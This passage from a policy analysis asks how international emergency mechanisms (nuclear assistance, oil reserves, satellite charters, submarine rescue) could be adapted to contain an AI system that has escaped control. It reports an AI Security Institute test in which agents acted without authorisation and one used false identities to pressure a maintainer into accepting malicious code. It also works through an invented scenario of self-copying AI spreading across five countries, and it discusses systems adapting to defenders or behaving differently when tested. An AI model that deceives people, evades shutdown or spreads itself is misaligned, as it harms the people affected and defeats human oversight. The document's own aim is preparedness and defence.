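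|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled resource | Experts and equipment on a register | Reserves worth 90 days of net imports | Images from members' satellites | Doses that manufacturers store | Rescue vehicles and ships on a register | Working hours from contracted companies |
| Trigger | Nuclear or radiological emergency | Supply disruption, judged case by case | Sudden disaster, but not war | Outbreak, usually confirmed | Submarine missing or in distress | Serious attack on a critical sector |
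| Decision rule | Affected state asks; each helper may refuse | Members agree jointly; each sets its own share | Authorized user calls; members do their best | Four agencies decide within two working days | Submarine's state accepts; navies volunteer | ENISA answers EU requests within 48 hours and may refuse |
| Command | Requesting state | Each government, over its own stocks | Each agency, over its own satellites | Health ministry runs the campaign | Submarine's state | Company works by agreement with the authority it helps |
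| Legal protection | Immunity and claims rules, with opt-outs | Competition-law exemptions for companies that share data | Users give up claims against members | Country clears the vaccine for import | State consents before rescuers dock | Agreement covers liability |
| Rehearsal | Exercises with field teams | Exercises every two years | Refresher exercises for on-call officers | Countries prepare, as Nigeria did in 2017 | Large exercise every three years | Unused hours can go to exercises |
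| Ending | Either side may end it; equipment returns | Members deliver the oil, then refill with no common date | Usually closes within about 30 days | Factories replace the doses | Crew is out or hope is gone; vehicles return | Non-EU access lapses after a year unless renewed |

Nobody has tried any of these designs in an AI emergency, so any judgement about what would transfer is inferred from how each part works in its own field. These judgements are untested unless a named author reports otherwise.

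### Expertise and capacity to line up in advance

Through RANET, a government facing an emergency can find out who has the skills it needs, and those experts can start work remotely before anyone travels. This works because the skills are rare, several countries have them, and much of the job needs only data. The same is true of AI, where an investigator can read a system's logs from anywhere. A register with remote support is probably the easiest feature to copy and the best one to start with.

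An AI register would need more frequent updates, however. RANET members must renew their entries every two years, and by then an expert's knowledge of a particular model would be out of date. Experts also need access to the models before an emergency. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. A registered specialist in London might therefore have had no experience with the newest American systems.

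Many of the people who could help in an emergency work for companies, and certification is a way to bring them in. RANET members vouch for company equipment, and the EU pays for responders' time in advance. Both methods would suit the parts of an AI emergency that resemble an ordinary cyber attack, such as tracing intrusions and cleaning hospital networks. But few outsiders know how an advanced model behaves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. The people best able to advise on one company's runaway system would often work for its competitors, which could gain from its failure. Independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood have less of a conflict of interest, but both reported on the Hugging Face intrusion only weeks after it ended, so it is unclear whether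 they could help during an emergency.

Under the IEA treaty, members hold oil in reserve before a shortage begins. A reserve of computer processors would be less useful in an AI emergency, because the urgent task is to take computing power away from an AI system. Spare computing capacity would still help hospitals and banks recover. Gruetzemacher also gives a political reason for having it, which is that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable.

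For the shutdown itself, governments would have to require readiness instead of a stock. They might require a large data centre to be able to suspend any customer within an hour, day or night, and to prove it in regular drills. Regulators could publish how long each centre took, much as the IEA publishes each country's reserves in days of imports. Regulators would also have some warning of when to tighten the requirement, because the EU code, as Zhang and colleagues note, asks developers to estimate when their models might pass its highest risk tier so that authorities can plan.

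Flexible contributions allowed 32 governments to agree on the 2026 oil release in a day. They suited oil because the total mattered more than who supplied it, so when Belgium delivered late, buyers could use other countries' oil. The same is true of experts, laboratories and money for repairs, so an AI mechanism could let countries contribute these flexibly. Flexible contributions wouldn't suit shutdowns, because a system that four countries have stopped may keep running in a fifth.

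### Starting the response and deciding who acts

Because the Charter has a call point, a flooded country does not need to know which agency has a satellite overhead. The victim of an AI system has a similar problem. Hugging Face, for example, could see an intrusion but not whose agents were behind it. A single desk, open at all hours, could send the intruders' traces to every large developer and cloud company at once. This would be a considerable improvement on the planned channel between Washington and Beijing. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether that channel's terms define an incident and who will answer at each end.

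The Charter's practice of rotating duty officers would probably not work for AI. A Russian officer learns little of value from an American request for flood maps, but an officer handling AI emergencies would learn which companies had lost control of their systems and how. A small permanent staff in a neutral country might be more acceptable. The staff would also have to know the people they were calling. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

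Verifying callers would be harder for an AI mechanism than for the Charter, whose operators check identities over a confidential telephone line. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action in the real world. One agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute had switched off some safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary products. But an AI system capable of such deception could also telephone an emergency desk and pretend to be a minister. Governments would need to verify callers with codes or devices exchanged in person.

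A small committee with a deadline suits vaccines because the four agencies control the doses. An AI committee could allocate a few specialists among several countries in much the same way, but it would not own any data centres. Its most useful power might be to declare an emergency within a few hours. That declaration could activate the national emergency powers that Chatham House proposes, which would be subject to court limits and strict transparency. Each government would then carry out a decision that its parliament had already approved.

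The committee would often have to act before anyone had confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. This rule would sometimes produce false alarms. An agent inside the Australian Medicare portal would have looked serious at first, but a government review later found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

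Members would also need a common scale of severity. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) observes that the IAEA's standard classification lets people interpret an event quickly without arguing over terms during a crisis. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise proposes the IAEA's scale of nuclear events as a model for classifying AI risks. Members could start from the voluntary guidance that three American agencies published on 16 October 2026. Eurasia Review reports that it defines a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. This definition doesn't grade severity, so a scale would still have to add levels of harm.

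### Interfaces, liability and practice

Data centres may need a software equivalent of the standard rescue seat fitted to submarines. It would be a common way to verify an emergency order, find the right accounts, copy the evidence and suspend those accounts, and it would be in place before any emergency. Without it, a company may have to cut off more users than an order covers. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

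A shared interface would not reach stolen models or models that anyone can download, because anyone running a copy could leave it out. It would also be an attractive target, since anyone who gained control of it could switch off other people's services. Gruetzemacher recommends that automatic shutdown devices disconnect systems if the devices themselves fail. This is sensible for an experimental AI system but dangerous for a computer that runs a hospital, so operators would have to keep the two kinds of system separate.

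Liability cover encourages helpers to respond to nuclear accidents by moving the financial risk to the requesting state. AI responders would have the same worry about liability, but the Assistance Convention's rule would cover too little of their work because it applies only to damage in places under the requesting state's control. A remote specialist helping one country could crash a payment system in another, and the system's owner could still sue. A cloud company would also want protection from claims by customers whose accounts it suspended by mistake.

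Responders may need permission as well as protection. Computer-access laws, for example, discouraged the Conficker group from cleaning infected machines. Chatham House recommends drafting crisis agreements in modules, with the main obligations fixed and other parts adaptable to the event. Governments could accept separate modules on liability and access before an emergency. Any opt-outs should be public, as they are under the Assistance Convention, so that responders know the risk before accessing a foreign system.

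Exercises would be easier to borrow than most other features, and AI responders would need them more than nuclear and health officials do. Those officials improved their systems over decades of real events. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that AI emergencies may be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn this way. The regular drills that Somani and colleagues recommend can train people but may mislead them about how the AI system will behave, because models can behave differently in a test. The best drills would probably be unannounced and have a measurable result, such as how many minutes it takes to suspend a test account after a verified order. In the 2025 nuclear exercise, by contrast, the teams knew the date in advance.

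### Five countries, one of which does not ask

An invented case shows how these features could work together. A developer in country A has lost control of an AI system. Copies are running on rented machines, spread equally across countries A, B, C, D and E, and have broken into hospital networks in B. E's government neither asks for help nor answers calls, perhaps because it doubts the evidence, fears embarrassment or has nobody on duty. The developer recognises its system after six hours, which is optimistic given that OpenAI took nine days.

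| Hour | Event | Request-based design, like the Assistance Convention | Pledge-based design, like an IEA collective action | Call-point design, like the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospitals in B find intruders | No request yet | No finding yet | No call yet |
| 2 | B raises the alarm | B asks for experts; other states check who is free | Secretariat starts to assess the scale | Duty officer asks developers and cloud companies everywhere to search |
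| 6 | Developer recognises its system | Developer tells A's government, which may tell B | Secretariat reports; governments begin consulting | Officer sends identifying details to all members |
| 12 | Companies find the copies | B's assistance plan awaits signatures | Governments are still consulting | Companies in A, B, C and D suspend the accounts; those in E wait for their government |
| 30 | E has still not answered | Experts help B's hospitals; nobody has asked them to work in E | A, B, C and D agree to shut down their copies; E abstains | New copies from E have more than replaced those lost, if the number doubles every six hours |

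The request-based design stalls in E at the start. B can get excellent help for its hospitals, but its request gives no one the right to touch a machine in E. A, C and D can stop copies on their own territory if their laws allow it, but the design doesn't oblige them to. Fukushima showed a related weakness, since Japan never asked for help through the nuclear network.

The pledge-based design stalls at two points. Governments need a finding and about a day of consultation before they can act, which matches the IEA's estimate of how long a decision takes. Each country then decides what to contribute and when, so E can abstain, or promise something and deliver it months later.

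The call-point design gets furthest, because the duty officer can start the search without knowing who is responsible. It stops working at hour 12, when somebody has to switch off a machine in country E. Satellites can photograph a country even if its government has not asked, but a foreign agency cannot suspend a data centre's customers remotely.

A simple calculation shows why the missing country matters so much. If the surviving copies can find new machines, then:

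time to recover = doubling time × log₂(original number ÷ surviving number)

With a fifth of the copies left, the system needs about 2.3 doublings to regain its original size. That takes 14 hours if the number doubles every six hours, 56 hours if it doubles daily and 16 days if it doubles weekly. If E had only 1 per cent of the copies, the system would need 6.6 doublings, or 40 hours at the fastest of these rates. So even a small country that did not act could undo most of the work within two days. The companies in A to D would be watching for new copies by then, which should slow the growth, but they would have to keep watching until someone dealt with E.

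The others would still have some options. If the developer hosts the model that the copies depend on, it can cut them all off from within A. A cloud company with data centres in E might suspend the accounts under its ordinary customer contracts, unless E forbids it. Network operators elsewhere could block traffic from the affected addresses, though this would cause some disruption for innocent users in E.

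No single design seems to be enough. A call point could begin the search, national laws passed in advance could authorise suspensions, and a request procedure could send experts to governments that wanted them. Members could also adopt a rule in the IEA's 1974 treaty that has never been used. Under it, emergency measures go ahead unless governments vote to stop them. If E had joined on those terms, a few hours of silence would count as consent and a company in E could act without waiting for a minister, but E might refuse to join for that reason.

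### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many researchers doubt that nuclear institutions are a good guide to AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, regard the two technologies as very different. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also see important limits to the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and collects the usual objections:

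- AI has uses throughout the economy.
- It is digital and hard to detect.
- Private companies lead its development.
- It changes quickly.
- Governments disagree about its risks, whereas Hiroshima had made the danger of atomic weapons obvious.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

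Belfield answers several of these points. He argues that training an advanced model takes enormous, visible facilities and that the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Independent tests can also produce the evidence governments need to agree on the risks. He admits that his case would be much weaker if training such models did not require more and more computing power. The case is also weaker for emergencies in general, because running a finished model can take far less equipment than training it.

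*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that proposals for an AI version of the IAEA must resolve a mismatch between nuclear materials and AI capabilities, or they will copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work.

Most of the debate over an "IAEA for AI" concerns inspections, which the IAEA uses to check that states are not secretly making weapons, and far less of it concerns emergency assistance. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, briefly suggests that a similar body could make sure that crisis channels work and that developers have emergency plans. Some doubts about inspection matter less for assistance. For example, concealment is less of a concern because a government that asks for help wants its helpers to see the problem. Private ownership is as much of an obstacle to assistance as to inspection, because a government cannot lend a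 company's experts or data.

Hatz's main conclusion is that comparing two fields can be useful even when they differ greatly, for instance by showing what to avoid. Fukushima, for example, shows that a register of willing helpers achieves nothing if the affected government does not use it, which would be equally true of reactors and software.

Lack of agreement may be the hardest obstacle to remove in advance. A former G20 negotiator points out in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can move quickly, citing the creation of the IEA after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Governments also agreed on the Assistance Convention quickly. But in both cases they acted after the damage, so a first AI emergency could come before a mechanism exists to deal with it.

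### Objections and replies

**Software may spread faster than governments decide.** Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could outpace human decisions. Even finding the cause may take days. RAND reports that in the exercise Smith and colleagues describe, about a week of game time passed before participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The EU's reporting deadlines of two and five days would not help much.

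The best reply is to make decisions before the emergency. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices collapse, and reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Gruetzemacher's automatic breakers for AI accidents would work the same way, and systems would then restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers looked for the cause. He considers the breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much harm. Slower joint action would still be useful after the breakers worked, because responders would have to find surviving copies and repair damaged systems. But if a system spread widely within minutes and no breaker caught it, none of the designs in the table would be fast enough.

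**The state at the source may refuse.** Governments have accepted stronger duties under the ban on chemical weapons. The organisation that enforces the ban can send inspectors to any member state and, Wasil reports, begin a special inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. An AI treaty could include a similar right of access. But Wasil also describes how the UN Security Council failed to adopt stricter measures against Syria because Russia backed the Syrian government. A right of access is therefore least reliable against a major power or its allies, and much of the most advanced AI is in the United States and China.

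Incentives might persuade smaller states to cooperate. Belfield proposes that only countries with approved safety rules should be able to import the most advanced chips. Governments could add emergency access to those rules. A country that wanted chips would then agree to access before it had anything to hide, although the threat of losing future imports might not change its mind during a crisis.

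**Helpers could learn secrets.** Companies have successfully resisted outside scrutiny for this reason before. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology takes close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

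Submarine rescue suggests a way to limit what AI developers must share. Navies give rescuers the dimensions of a hatch and keep the rest of the submarine secret. An AI developer could likewise tell responders how to recognise and stop its system without handing over the model or explaining how it was trained. Its own staff could run tests outsiders requested. This would probably be enough to suspend known accounts. If the system behaved in a way its developer could not explain, outside experts would need deeper access, and the company would have to decide whom to trust while the harm continued.

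**The system may adapt to the response.** Unlike a radioactive cloud, a hostile AI system might react to defenders, as Conficker's creator did, but much faster. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which stop once people break the connections that drive them, from hostile systems, which work against the people trying to contain them. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

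Responders could make it harder for an AI system to adapt by acting in several places at once and keeping their plans off any network the system might read. They would also need separate communications. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. A similar system could serve an emergency desk. However, secrecy could make governments less willing to trust the mechanism. RANET and the Charter build trust partly by publishing their procedures, whereas members of an AI mechanism would have to rely on plans that few people had seen.

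**Promised help may weaken prevention.** A developer might take more risks if it expected governments to deal with the consequences, a problem economists call moral hazard. The danger is probably greater for AI than for nuclear power, because the owner of a damaged reactor loses an expensive plant however good the foreign help is, while an AI developer could keep its model, its data centres and most of its customers after harming somebody abroad.

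Emergency help also cannot replace prevention. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports the view of Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, that people could lose control of a system if its goal differs from what they intended, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it stands in the way. Within hours, responders can realistically change only the system's surroundings, by cutting connections and computing power. In an open letter in October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, asked developers to act earlier by keeping advanced models isolated from external networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign and sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Better engineering would also be prevention, so his view does not support relying on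 emergency help.

Existing mechanisms offer two ways to limit the problem. IEA members must hold their own oil, and authorities requesting help from the EU's reserve are expected to be using their own resources already. An AI mechanism could require similar preparation from every government and company that wanted its help. It could also adapt the Assistance Convention's rule on costs by charging the developer instead of the requesting state, which would give companies a financial reason to prevent emergencies.
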